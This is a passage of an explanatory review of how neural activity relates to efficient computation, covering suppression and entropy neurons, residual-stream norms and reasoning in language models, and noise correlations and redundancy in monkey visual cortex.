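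The figure depends on the test. When the researchers measured absolute changes in prediction error instead, the share was 45%. A stricter test, which recalculated the head's attention using only the directions of the predicted tokens, recovered 25%. Allowing for related words and adjusting the attention for each token raised this to 61%. Copy suppression is probably the head's main role, but something besides the predicted token also affects its attention.

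It isn't clear why training produces such a head. McDougall and colleagues give three possible reasons:

- It reduces overconfidence. The head makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads make it more so, but this could be a side effect.
- It corrects earlier heads that copy words too readily, as the "love" example suggests.
- It corrects a quirk of GPT-2, which uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. This gives every token a tendency to predict itself.

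The third reason cannot be the whole explanation, because weaker copy suppression also occurs in Pythia models, which use separate matrices. The researchers proposed checking whether the heads appear at the same time as copying during training, but had not done so.

The head improves predictions on average, but it makes them worse almost as often as it makes them better. A drop in a predicted word's logit is therefore not evidence that the word was wrong.

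### Suppression neurons in the last layers

Individual neurons can also lower the logits of particular tokens. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) identified such neurons by multiplying each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix, which shows which logits the neuron would change. A suppression neuron strongly lowers the logits of a few tokens, such as those ending in "ing", but barely affects most of the vocabulary. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a few tokens.

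In GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, prediction neurons become common around the middle of the network and peak about 85% of the way through. In the final layers, suppression neurons outnumber them. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons delete features that are no longer needed, rule out unsuitable tokens or reduce overconfidence. In some Pythia models, the predictions read from the stream become less certain in the last layers, which fits the idea that suppression neurons reduce overconfidence. But the researchers did not remove the suppression neurons to see which of these effects would disappear.

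Gerstner and Schütze cite an earlier finding that suppression neurons tend to activate when a token from the group they suppress is plausible but not certain. Their activity can therefore help predict the next token. When Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token would be "ing", the best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons.

In all 11 models, MLP outputs were also largest in the final layers, where suppression neurons are most common. Activity measured by the size of these outputs would therefore rise just as the model was ruling out words.

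### Entropy neurons

Another group of neurons in the last layer lowers the model's confidence without targeting any particular token. Researchers measure confidence by entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how these entropy neurons act.

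Entropy neurons have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions to nearly zero, and entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. Their output still makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final normalisation divides the whole vector by a larger number and shrinks the components that do affect the logits.

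Suppose the useful part of the state has length 10, and entropy neurons add a perpendicular vector of length 17.3. The total length doubles to 20, so normalisation halves every logit:

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 87% | 2 | 67% |
| B | 2 | 12% | 1 | 24% |
| C | 0 | 2% | 0 | 9% |

The tokens keep the same ranking, but the model gives A a much lower probability. More internal activity produced a weaker output signal, so neither the length of the final state nor the size of the logits shows on its own whether activity fell.

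To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activations of individual entropy neurons with their averages while keeping the normalisation factor fixed. For some of these neurons, fixing the factor removed most of the replacement's effect on prediction error, but it made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons. The researchers found entropy neurons in several model families, in models as large as LLaMA2 7B.

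They also gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat. The model becomes very confident during the repeat because it can copy the next token from the first occurrence. Preventing one entropy neuron from rising above its earlier average reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. In ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased the error when the model was right but prevented very large errors when it was confidently wrong. The evidence that entropy neurons correct overconfidence is stronger than the evidence that suppression neurons do, because it comes from changing the neurons' activity and measuring the result.

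Later work has confirmed the mechanism and found limits to it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing the three strongest entropy neurons from GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by over 3% but changed prediction error by only 0.1%. In the same study, models were retrained without normalisation, which left these neurons with no factor to act on. Those models were overconfident, but the loss of the entropy neurons in the last layer did not fully explain this.

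*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions, which differ in confidence. Both had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so these neurons do not explain the difference in confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) raises the possibility that entropy neurons help control copying from the text, because the attention heads that continue repeated passages affect these neurons' activity.

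### Signals that fade without erasure

A signal can also lose influence when no component acts against it. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, reports that the stream's norm grows by about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL. Over the model's 48 layers, that is about an eightfold increase. An early output that stays the same size therefore falls to about an eighth of its original share of the stream. Later components read the stream after it is normalised, so they receive only this reduced share.

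The projection ratio distinguishes this from erasure. Suppose an early head writes (3, 0) and later components add (0, 9), so the stream becomes (3, 9). The early output is still fully present, and its projection ratio is still 1. But if normalisation scales the stream to length 1, the early signal has size 0.32, down from 1 before the later components wrote. Unlike an even shrinking of the whole state, this loss survives normalisation, because the early signal is now smaller relative to the rest of the stream.

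One proposed explanation for the residual stream's growth is that normalisation makes old features hard to cancel exactly but easy to overshadow with slightly larger new ones. Some growth would occur anyway, because layers add vectors that mostly do not cancel. Csordás and colleagues point out that before training, every layer's output has the same expected size, so later outputs are smaller relative to the stream. Training could compensate by enlarging later layers' weights, but the usual penalty on large weights discourages this. So growth alone does not show that a model uses it to discard old signals.

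In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's output relative to the residual stream dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, but it affected the next-token prediction as much as skipping an earlier layer did, so a relatively small output can still be important to the prediction.

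A later component can recover a faded signal by reading it with larger weights. But larger weights also amplify any newer signals that overlap with that readout, so fading can increase interference even though the original information is still there. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) describes early features as progressively diluted and hard for later layers to retrieve.

Several designs from 2026 try to prevent this. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a design, from the team behind the Kimi models, that replaces the running sum with a weighted selection from the outputs of previous layers. A later layer can then give an early output more weight instead of receiving it at a preset, shrinking share.

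*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) keeps the running sum but rescales each layer's output so that it changes the stream's direction by a controlled amount, regardless of the stream's magnitude. This evens out the layers' contributions. It also lets the model estimate how much a layer could contribute before running it, and skip layers that would add little. The resulting models are similarly capable and need less computation per token. An ordinary transformer saves no computation when a layer contributes little, because it computes the layer's full output before normalisation makes that output's effect small.

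*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tests a design with two streams. One holds the answer, and layers can only add to it. The other is a scratchpad. Layers can explicitly erase content from it by subtracting whatever lies along a learned direction before they write something new, so old content doesn't have to remain under newer, larger outputs.

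## Does a language model's activity fall on easy inputs or on hard ones?

If lower activity meant more efficient computation, a language model should be less active on inputs it handles easily. Results from 2026 are mixed. On hard inputs, a model's final state is concentrated in fewer dimensions, which looks like lower activity. But when a model reasons, its state vectors get longer, which looks like higher activity.

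### Harder questions and more concentrated states

Jin and colleagues studied the last hidden state, which is the residual stream after the final layer at the last token of the prompt. The model uses this state to choose the first token of its answer. Their main measure was Top-k energy, the share of a state's squared length that comes from its largest entries. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to about 70 billion parameters and prompted them to answer without writing out their reasoning.

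They varied difficulty in four ways:

- **Harder problems.** They compared mathematics problems that came with difficulty ratings, from the MATH-500 and DeepMath-103K collections.
- **More wrong options.** They took multiple-choice questions with ten options and added five or ten plausible wrong ones, for example by changing the sign of an existing option.
- **Contradictory text.** They put a passage before the question that contradicted what the model had learned, such as a definition of a programming variable that called it a "random variable".
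- **Longer text.** They surrounded the same question with increasing amounts of background text.

Concentration rose in all four cases. Contradictory text raised the Top-5% energy of Qwen2.5-3B by about 0.06, and extra options raised it in nearly all of 14 academic subjects. On MATH-500, the correlation between difficulty and concentration in Qwen2.5-7B was stronger than 0.89. Accuracy was lower where concentration was higher, with a correlation of −0.92.

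The relationship is much weaker for individual problems. On DeepMath-103K, the correlation between difficulty and Top-5% energy was 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so difficulty accounted for about 2% and 7% of the variation in energy, respectively.

The MATH-500 figure is probably so much higher because it appears to compare averages for five difficulty levels. Suppose each level has 100 problems, average concentration rises by 0.01 per level, and individual problems vary around their level's average with a standard deviation of 0.05. The correlation would be about 0.27 across the 500 problems, but about 0.94 across the five averages. Concentration can therefore help rank sets of problems by difficulty, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular problem is hard.

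The result also depends on where and when researchers measure. In layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, harder problems produced slightly less concentrated states. Jin and colleagues also found that the pattern was noticeably less stable when models wrote out their reasoning, as many models now do on hard problems.

Some comparisons change other things besides difficulty. Extra answer options make the prompt longer, and longer prompts had more concentrated states even when the question stayed the same. Adding obviously wrong options would show how much of the effect comes from length alone.

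Length cannot explain every case, though. Jin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B what colour mangoes are on the inside, with different text before the question. The Top-5% energy was 0.57 when the question followed a sentence about the colour of bananas, and 0.76 when it followed the single unrelated word "Promotion", although the second prompt was shorter. The question was no harder, so the strangeness of the prompt may have mattered more than difficulty.

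Jin and colleagues also used concentration to choose worked examples for a prompt, matching their difficulty to that of the question. Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of MATH-500 with this method and 75.2% with Auto-CoT, an existing method, a difference of seven problems out of 500. The method also chose examples with similar content, so the gain may not come from matching difficulty.

### A few very large entries

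Jin and colleagues interpret higher concentration as the model using a narrower set of features. But in the mango test, the largest 5% of entries accounted for 57% to 76% of the squared length, so a change in a few large entries can determine the result.

Suppose a state has 100 entries, one equal to 30 and the rest equal to 3. Its Top-1% energy is 0.50. If the large entry rises to 40 and nothing else changes, the Top-1% energy rises to 0.64, even though the model hasn't stopped using any of the other entries.

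Features don't necessarily correspond to individual entries of the residual stream, so a more concentrated state could represent as many features, or more. Researchers would have to identify and count the features to show that a hard question activates fewer of them.

### Familiar material in a small model

Jin and colleagues explain their results by proposing that a model learns to spread activity over many dimensions for material it has mastered, and that it cannot use these broad representations for unfamiliar inputs. This is the opposite of the simple efficiency reading, in which practice should leave fewer units active.

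To study how the pattern develops, they trained small transformers on artificial facts, each linking two entities by a relation. Some facts followed from others by rules, in the way that "parent of a parent" implies "grandparent". They then tested the models on facts from training and on new facts that the rules implied. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, gave these results after 2,500 training steps:

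| Facts tested | Accuracy | Top-5% energy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 81% | 0.296 |
| New, from rules of three or more steps | 63% | 0.298 |
| New, from rules of one or two steps | 38% | 0.301 |

The differences in concentration are small, and the smaller models showed no clear pattern. Jin and colleagues explain that shorter rules gave harder questions because several answers often satisfied a short rule, while a long rule usually allowed only one or a few. The two groups of new facts therefore differed in ambiguity, so the higher concentration on the harder group could reflect uncertainty between answers instead of unfamiliarity.

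The main evidence for the familiarity explanation is that concentration rose and then fell during training, as described earlier. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model first selects a few useful features and later spreads the information over a broader, more reliable set. Accuracy stayed high as concentration fell, so forgetting does not explain the fall.

But a spread-out state alone doesn't show that the model has mastered the task. The Top-5% energy ended up almost where it was before training, and independent random numbers from a normal distribution have about the same value, 0.28. Only the accuracy distinguishes the trained model's spread-out states from random ones.

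Their mathematical explanation is also only loosely connected to the experiment. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that average absolute activation can fall early in training and rise later. In the proof, the early fall comes from weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights, but they trained the small models without it. The later rise comes from training examples that are still hard for the model, while they attribute spread-out states to examples it has mastered. Unlike Top-k energy, average absolute activation also depends on scale, so a proof about one does not establish the same pattern in the other.

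### Longer states during reasoning

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, measured the length of a model's states while it wrote its answer. For each question, they compared a direct answer with a "thinking" response, which included written-out reasoning. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer to separate its features, and called the five whose activation rose most in thinking responses "reasoning features".

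In Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the norm changed little over the first three quarters of the layers and rose sharply in the last quarter. The reasoning features followed a similar pattern. In Llama models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the norm rose mostly in the final few layers. Norms were higher in thinking responses than in direct answers at the same layer.

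Zhang and colleagues then proved a theorem that links the norm to the reasoning features. It rests on four assumptions:

1. The autoencoder's feature directions have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another.
2. The autoencoder reconstructs the model's states with little error.
3. The average state in a thinking response consists of a base part, which the direct answer shares, and a reasoning part nearly perpendicular to it.
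4. Separate sets of features represent the two parts.

The full proof also assumes that the base features are about equally active in both kinds of response. The main step is then Pythagoras's theorem:

‖reasoning part‖² ≈ ‖average thinking state‖² − ‖average direct state‖²

The total activation of the reasoning features increases by roughly one to √k times the norm of the reasoning part, where k is the number of active reasoning features. With 25 active features, the upper limit is five times the lower one, so the norm limits the increase but doesn't determine it exactly.

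Zhang and colleagues checked the assumptions in Qwen3-4B and Llama3-8B, averaging over the last quarter of the layers. The base part had a length of 186.1 and the reasoning part 116.9, with a cosine similarity of 0.057. From these values, the formula gives a length of about 127 for the reasoning part, which is 9% too high. The approximation is therefore reasonable in late layers, but it would be much worse in layer 5, where the similarity was 0.314.

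The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption, that reasoning adds a vector perpendicular to the base part of the state. Adding a perpendicular vector always makes a state longer, so this assumption implies that reasoning increases the norm. Without it, the norm could fall. If the base part were (10, 0) and the reasoning part (−4, 3), the sum would be (6, 3) and the norm would fall from 10 to 6.7. The measurements, not the theorem, provide the evidence that this does not happen in late layers.

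The first assumption is less secure than the low average overlap between feature directions (0.0173) suggests, because small overlaps can add up. If 100 features each have an activation of 1 and every pair overlaps by 0.0173, the squared activations sum to 100 and the overlaps add another 171. Overlaps of opposite signs cancel, so the real error may be much smaller, but a low average overlap does not guarantee a small error.

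The theorem is also about the length of the average state, which can differ from the average length of the states. The states (5, 0) and (−5, 0) both have length 5, but their average has length 0. So even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't show that a long state at a particular token means intense reasoning there.

### Correlations across layers

Zhang and colleagues also report that the norm and the activation of the reasoning features are correlated across layers in four models, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. A rank correlation measures how closely two quantities follow the same order from low to high.

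Any two quantities that grow with depth will have a high correlation of this kind. The layer number, which contains no information about reasoning, would have a correlation of 1 with any quantity that increased at every layer. The norm of the residual stream usually grows from layer to layer on all kinds of text, and a sparse autoencoder's activations tend to grow with it, so shared growth could explain much of the result.

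Zhang and colleagues compared the norm with three entropy-based measures, which mostly correlated negatively with the reasoning features. This comparison does not solve the problem, because one of the three was the uncertainty of the next-token prediction at each layer. Predictions usually become more certain towards the output, so one would expect a negative correlation from depth alone.

A better test would compare tokens within one layer to see whether those whose states have larger norms also have more active reasoning features. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. In layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, words such as "if", "then" and "but" were prominent both among the tokens with the largest norms and among those with the most active reasoning features. But the two groups overlapped only partly, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that factors unrelated to reasoning can also give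 a state a large norm.

Comparing thinking responses with direct answers also controls for depth. Norms are higher when a model writes out its reasoning, although the two kinds of response also differ in wording and length.

### Shrinking the longest states

To test whether long states matter to the answer, Zhang and colleagues shrank some of them to a tenth of their length in the last quarter of the layers. They chose either tokens with unusually large norms or the same share of tokens at random. For Qwen3-14B, shrinking 1% of the tokens in each of these layers had the following effects on accuracy:

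| Benchmark | Unchanged | Random tokens | High-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 66.3% | 43.3% | 30.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.1% | 90.3% | 86.1% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 58.8% | 46.8% | 11.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 73.6% | 60.2% | 50.9% |

High-norm tokens were more important than random ones on every benchmark. The same was true of most of the other models, though the gap was often smaller in the Llama models. (The published results of random shrinking for Qwen3-32B appear to be in the wrong columns, so they can't be compared.)

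It is less clear whether these tokens matter specifically for reasoning. In one example, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3 a problem about how three friends shared some money. When they shrank 271 of 2,048 tokens at random, the text was full of foreign words and stray symbols, but the model still reached the right answer. When they shrank 91 high-norm tokens, the text broke down into fragments and repeated dollar signs. A model that can no longer write coherent text will fail at any task, whether or not it needs reasoning.

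### Making states longer

Zhang and colleagues used the norm in three methods for improving answers, none of which needs further training. The first runs a layer again when the norm is unusually high for the current response. The second adds an earlier high-norm state to the current one. The third generates several responses and uses their norms to choose one.

The methods improved scores by an average of 4.51% relative to the original models, and by 9.13% on difficult tasks such as AIME. For example, repeating layers raised Qwen3-4B's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 60% to 70%, but with eight repetitions the score dropped to 37%. More processing at high-norm tokens therefore did not always help.

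The methods worsened performance on some tasks that depend mainly on recalling facts. Repeating layers lowered Qwen3-4B's score on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, from 28.8% to 25.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model derives answers it should retrieve. They conclude that the norm reflects how intensively a model computes, and that raising it helps only on some tasks.

However, the results don't show that a longer state uses more computation, since larger numbers take no more arithmetic than smaller ones. The methods that repeat layers or generate extra responses do use more computation, but only because they run more steps.

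### How both results can be true

Jin and colleagues measured concentration, which ignores scale, and Zhang and colleagues measured scale. A small example shows that a state can become longer and more concentrated while its average absolute activation falls:

| State | Average absolute activation | Norm | Top-25% energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 3 | 6 | 0.25 |
| (7, 1, 1, 1) | 2.5 | 7.2 | 0.94 |
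| (3.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.25 | 3.6 | 0.94 |

If an easy input produced the first state and a hard input produced the second, the hard input would have lower activity by average absolute value but higher activity by norm. The third state is the second with every value halved. It is as concentrated as the second but has a lower norm than the first, so a concentrated state can have either a high or a low norm.

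The studies also differed in what they compared. Jin and colleagues mostly compared harder questions with easier ones before the model had written anything, whereas Zhang and colleagues mostly compared two ways of answering the same question while the model was writing. Whether a model writes out its reasoning is a separate matter from how hard it finds the question.

Zhang and colleagues also compared benchmarks of different difficulty. In late layers of Qwen3-8B, responses to AIME and GPQA had two to three times the total norm of responses to school mathematics problems. But this total sums the norms of all tokens in a response, so it grows with length. A 2,000-token response with an average norm of 100 has a total of 200,000, while a 500-token response with a higher average norm of 110 has a total of 55,000.

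The norm's growth from the first measured layer to the last was also greatest on AIME and GPQA. Because this growth depends less on response length, it is better evidence that hard tasks produce larger norms. Other features of the norm depended more on the kind of task. Mathematics produced rare, large peaks, while tasks that relied more on knowledge produced frequent, smaller ones.

A more direct measure is how much of the model an input needs. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) measures the error from using only part of a model, for parts of different sizes. An input gets a high score if the error stays large until most of the model is in use. Inputs tended to need less of the model when it predicted a common word. The correlation was weak, averaging 0.22 across models, but positive in all of them.

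This result fits the efficiency interpretation better than a fall in activation would, because the measure includes whether the output is preserved. It also suggests that familiar inputs may need fewer parts of the model even if, as Jin and colleagues propose, they produce more spread-out final states. But a common word isn't always easy to predict, so the finding is about frequency more than difficulty.

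### Unfamiliar images

Research on image classifiers had already linked feature norms to familiarity, but in a different direction from what the work on reasoning might suggest. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) describes earlier findings that the feature vector, usually the last set of activations before the class scores, often has a smaller norm for images unlike those in training. A low norm could therefore indicate that an image shows something the network was not trained to recognise.

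The usual explanation is that training tends to lengthen the feature vectors of familiar images because it rewards high probabilities for correct answers. Each class score is the feature vector multiplied by that class's weights, so doubling the vector doubles the gap between two scores (leaving aside constants). If the correct class leads a single rival by 2 points, its probability is 88%. Doubling the vector raises the lead to 4 points and the probability to 98%. An unfamiliar image matches the learned features less well and tends to produce a shorter vector.

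The rule has exceptions, since unrecognisable images and images designed to fool a network can strongly activate its features. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) points out that a detector may also flag a perfect picture of a cat as unfamiliar because the picture's feature vector has an unusually high norm. Rescaling every feature vector to length 1 substantially improved detection of images very different from the training data.

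*Mahalanobis++* (2025) found a similar problem with a method that measures how far an image's features lie from those of known classes. The method could misclassify unfamiliar images with small norms as familiar. In one test, halving the norms of the unfamiliar images caused the method to classify all of them as familiar. Rescaling the features reduced the problem. Some of the networks also violated the assumptions behind norm-based detectors, which suggests that those detectors may need specially trained networks. A small norm is therefore a clue to unfamiliarity only in some classifiers.

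Zhang and colleagues use the same explanation for the long states they found in language models. They argue that training makes large corrections when the model gives the right token a low probability. Tokens that are hard to predict, including important steps in reasoning, would receive many such corrections and end up with longer states. On this account, a state's length reflects how much training has corrected the model on similar tokens, so long states could occur on inputs that are both difficult and familiar.

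The argument from image classifiers does not carry over directly, because language models such as Llama normalise the final state before scoring the next token. Lengthening that state therefore does not in itself raise the probability of the right token, and training does not directly encourage it. Training could still strengthen what particular layers add to the state at reasoning steps, which would lengthen it indirectly, but the explanation for image classifiers does not show that this happens.

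## Does weaker correlation or coupling between units improve the code?

Units can become less correlated while each stays as active as before. This may make the code more efficient, because units that no longer repeat one another may carry more information together. Whether they do depends on the kind of variation they share and on how each unit responds to the stimulus.

### Signal correlation and noise correlation

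A neuron's response varies even when an animal sees the same stimulus repeatedly. The average over many repeats is the neuron's signal for that stimulus, and the deviations from the average are its noise. Two neurons have a positive signal correlation if their averages rise and fall together across different stimuli, and a positive noise correlation if their deviations rise and fall together over repeats of one stimulus. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* describes two neurons in V4, an area midway along the visual pathway, with a signal correlation of 0.85. Both respond similarly to binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' images that gives a sense of depth.

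Averaging over many neurons removes noise only if the noise is independent. If N neurons each have noise variance v, and every pair has noise correlation r, the average of their responses has a noise variance of:

variance of the average = v/N + r · v · (N − 1)/N

With v = 1 and independent noise, averaging 100 neurons reduces the variance to 0.01. With a correlation of 0.1, it reduces the variance only to 0.109. Adding more neurons can't bring it below 0.1, which is the variance from averaging just ten independent neurons.

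### Two units

Averaging is not always the best way to read a population, though. Linear Fisher information measures how well the best linear readout can distinguish two very similar stimuli:

I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′

Here f′ lists how much each unit's average response changes when the stimulus changes slightly, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. Suppose two units have the same noise variance v and the same sensitivity s. If both respond to the change in the same direction, the information is:

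I = 2s² / (v(1 + r))

If one unit's response rises when the other's falls, it is:

I = 2s² / (v(1 − r))

When the units respond in the same direction, the best readout adds their responses, which also adds up their shared noise. When they respond in opposite directions, the best readout subtracts one response from the other, which cancels the shared noise. Lowering r from 0.3 to 0.1 therefore raises the information by 18% in the first case and lowers it by 22% in the second.

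Even a unit that does not respond to the stimulus can be useful. If only one of the two units is sensitive, the information is s² / (v(1 − r²)). With r = 0.3, that is 10% more than the sensitive unit provides alone, because the readout can use the other unit to estimate and subtract some of the noise. Silencing the insensitive unit would reduce activity but lose this extra information.

These comparisons assume v stays the same. A correlation is a covariance divided by the units' variability, so it can also fall when each unit gains independent noise. If two units start with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.3, adding independent noise with a variance of 2 to each lowers their correlation from 0.3 to 0.1. If they respond in the same direction, their information falls by 61%, whereas the same drop in correlation raised it by 18% when the variance was fixed.

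### Larger populations

The effect can be much larger in a population. Azeredo da Silveira and Berry (2014), in *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons*, modelled two pools of neurons, each responding more to one of two stimuli. Correlation within a pool increased the error rate, but positive correlation between the pools reduced it by many orders of magnitude, even with fewer than 100 neurons and correlations of about 0.01 to 0.03.

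Such weak correlations can matter. Suppose each pool has 45 neurons, with a correlation of 0.01 within pools and 0.03 between them. The difference between the pools' averages then has only 9% of the noise variance it would have if the neurons were independent, so its standard deviation is 30% as large. If each stimulus would lie three standard deviations from the decision boundary with independent neurons, there would be about one error in 740 trials. With the reduced noise, the distance is ten standard deviations and errors practically disappear. This benefit requires the right pattern of correlations across the population, and would be lost if all the correlations were removed.

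The average correlation is therefore a poor guide to how much information a population holds. The table compares four populations of 1,000 units, each of which would provide 1 unit of information alone:

| Response to the stimulus | Noise correlations | Average correlation | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 0 | 1,000 |
| All in the same direction | 0.1 for every pair | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Half in each direction | 0.1 for every pair | 0.1 | 1,111 |
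| Half in each direction | 0.01 within each half, −0.01 between halves | About 0 | 91 |

In the last population, the correlations are tiny and average close to zero, yet they remove over 90% of the information. This happens because the noise raises some units and lowers others in the same pattern as a change in the stimulus would, so no readout can distinguish it from a real change.

In 2014, Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues showed that only noise of this kind can limit the information in a very large population. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* sets out their result. The noise covariance has two parts:

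Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ

If I₀ is the information the population would have with the first part alone, then:

1/I = 1/I₀ + ε

The information can never exceed 1/ε, which is 100 for the last population in the table. Ten times as many units would raise it only from 91 to 99. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains where such noise could come from. Cortical neurons receive input from a smaller population, so they inherit its noise along with its signal, and adding cortical neurons cannot average that noise away.

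Researchers disagree about whether recordings from the cortex show this limit. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports signs of it. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reached the opposite conclusion after analyzing recordings from the primary visual cortex of five mice, with roughly 18,000 to 21,000 neurons per mouse. The largest noise components partly aligned with the signal, but not closely enough to limit the information. Their formula implies that, in one mouse, quadrupling the number of neurons would roughly double the information at any population size.

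This conclusion extrapolates beyond the neurons recorded. The cortex also cannot hold more information about an image than the retina sends it, a limit that Moosavi and colleagues acknowledge but leave out of their theory. The retina may have harmful correlations too. In *Information Geometry of the Retinal Representation Manifold*, removing noise correlations from a model of retinal responses made stimuli easier to distinguish at every population size.

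### Attention and correlation in V4

The best-known fall in noise correlation occurs when an animal pays attention. In 2009, Marlene Cohen and John Maunsell published recordings from V4 in two monkeys that watched a striped pattern on each side of a screen. A cue showed the monkey which pattern to attend to, and it had to respond when that pattern's stripes changed orientation. Kanashiro, Ocker and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Attentional modulation of neuronal variability in circuit models of cortex* (2017). Attention lowered the average noise correlation from 0.065 to 0.045. The covariance fell by 34% while the variance of individual neurons rose by less than 2%, so extra independent noise does not explain the lower correlation.

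Attention also raised the average firing rate, from 20.6 to 22.0 spikes per second, while the neurons became less correlated. A researcher who measured only correlation would therefore report a fall in activity, even though the neurons fired more.

It is less clear how much the lower correlation helps the animal. Earlier studies estimated that it accounts for about 80% of the improvement in perception from attention. But that figure depends on assumptions about how the rest of the brain reads V4's activity, and in theory the best readout for a particular task can be largely unaffected by the average correlation.

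Ni, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *A general decoding strategy explains the relationship between behavior and correlated variability*, proposed a reason the average might still matter. They recorded V4 neurons in two monkeys during a similar task. They trained a task-specific linear decoder to distinguish the starting orientation from one particular changed orientation, and a linear choice decoder to predict what the monkey would do. They then tested how well the choice decoder distinguished the same two orientations.

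Attention barely affected the task-specific decoder but considerably improved the choice decoder. The choice decoder also did worse when average noise correlation was higher (the correlation between performance and noise correlation was −0.38 in one monkey and −0.30 in the other), while the task-specific decoder showed no significant relationship. Ni and colleagues suggest that the brain uses one set of readout weights for many stimuli instead of the best set for each. Lower noise correlation could then improve perception even if the neurons held almost the same amount of information.

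### Adding correlation with light

Nandy, Nassi and colleagues tested the effect of correlation directly in *Optogenetically induced low-frequency correlations impair perception* (2019). In two monkeys, they made neurons in a small patch of V4 light-sensitive, then shone a laser on the patch during some trials of an orientation task. The laser's brightness rose and fell four to five times per second. This raised slow noise correlations to about the level found when the monkeys attended elsewhere, without significantly changing average firing rates.

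The monkeys then needed a larger orientation change to notice it, but only when attending to the part of the screen that the stimulated neurons represent. When the laser's brightness varied 20 times per second, the spikes followed its rhythm about as closely and faster correlations increased, but performance did not change significantly.

This is stronger evidence than the attention studies provide, because the researchers used the laser to change the correlations while average activity stayed about the same. The laser also changed the timing of spikes, which could have impaired perception in other ways. But Nandy and colleagues found no sign that performance depended on where in the laser's cycle the target appeared, or that the laser altered the neurons' orientation preferences.

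The neurons at each site mostly preferred similar orientations, so they resemble the pair of units that respond in the same direction, for which shared noise is harmful. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the laser added shared noise to neurons with opposite preferences.

### Redundancy that rises with learning

Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, found that learning a visual task made neurons more redundant, the opposite of what Barlow's idea of efficient coding suggests. They trained two monkeys to tell whether a noisy, changing pattern was mainly horizontal or vertical and, in a second task, to distinguish the two diagonals. Each pattern lasted 1.6 seconds, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. Over weeks of training, they recorded an average of 34 V4 units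 per session in one monkey and 83 in the other.

They measured redundancy as:

redundancy = I_shuffle − I_real

I_real is the linear Fisher information in the recorded responses. I_shuffle is the information after the researchers shuffle the trials separately for each neuron, which removes the noise correlations but leaves each neuron's responses unchanged. If I_shuffle is larger than I_real, the neurons' information overlaps.

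Redundancy rose during training in all four combinations of monkey and task, with the redundant share of each neuron's information increasing from about zero to 50%. Redundancy was also higher in sessions where the monkeys performed better, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.74. Average noise correlation fell in one of the four cases, rose in another and did not change in the other two, so measuring only the average would have missed the effect.

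The recorded neurons became more redundant without losing information. I_real increased with learning in three of the four cases and showed no significant trend in the fourth. I_shuffle increased faster, so the gap between the two measures widened.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose four neurons respond in the same direction and have independent noise, and each provides 1 unit of information. Now let each neuron mix the group's average response into its own until its noise variance has halved. Each neuron alone then provides 2 units, and every pair has a noise correlation of one third. A readout that can undo the mixing loses nothing:

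| Neurons read | Information before mixing | Information after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

After mixing, I_shuffle is 8 and I_real is 4, so half of each neuron's information is redundant. The four neurons together hold as much information as before, but a later area that reads only one or two of them receives more. This redundancy could help explain why single sensory neurons can sometimes distinguish stimuli about as well as the whole animal does.

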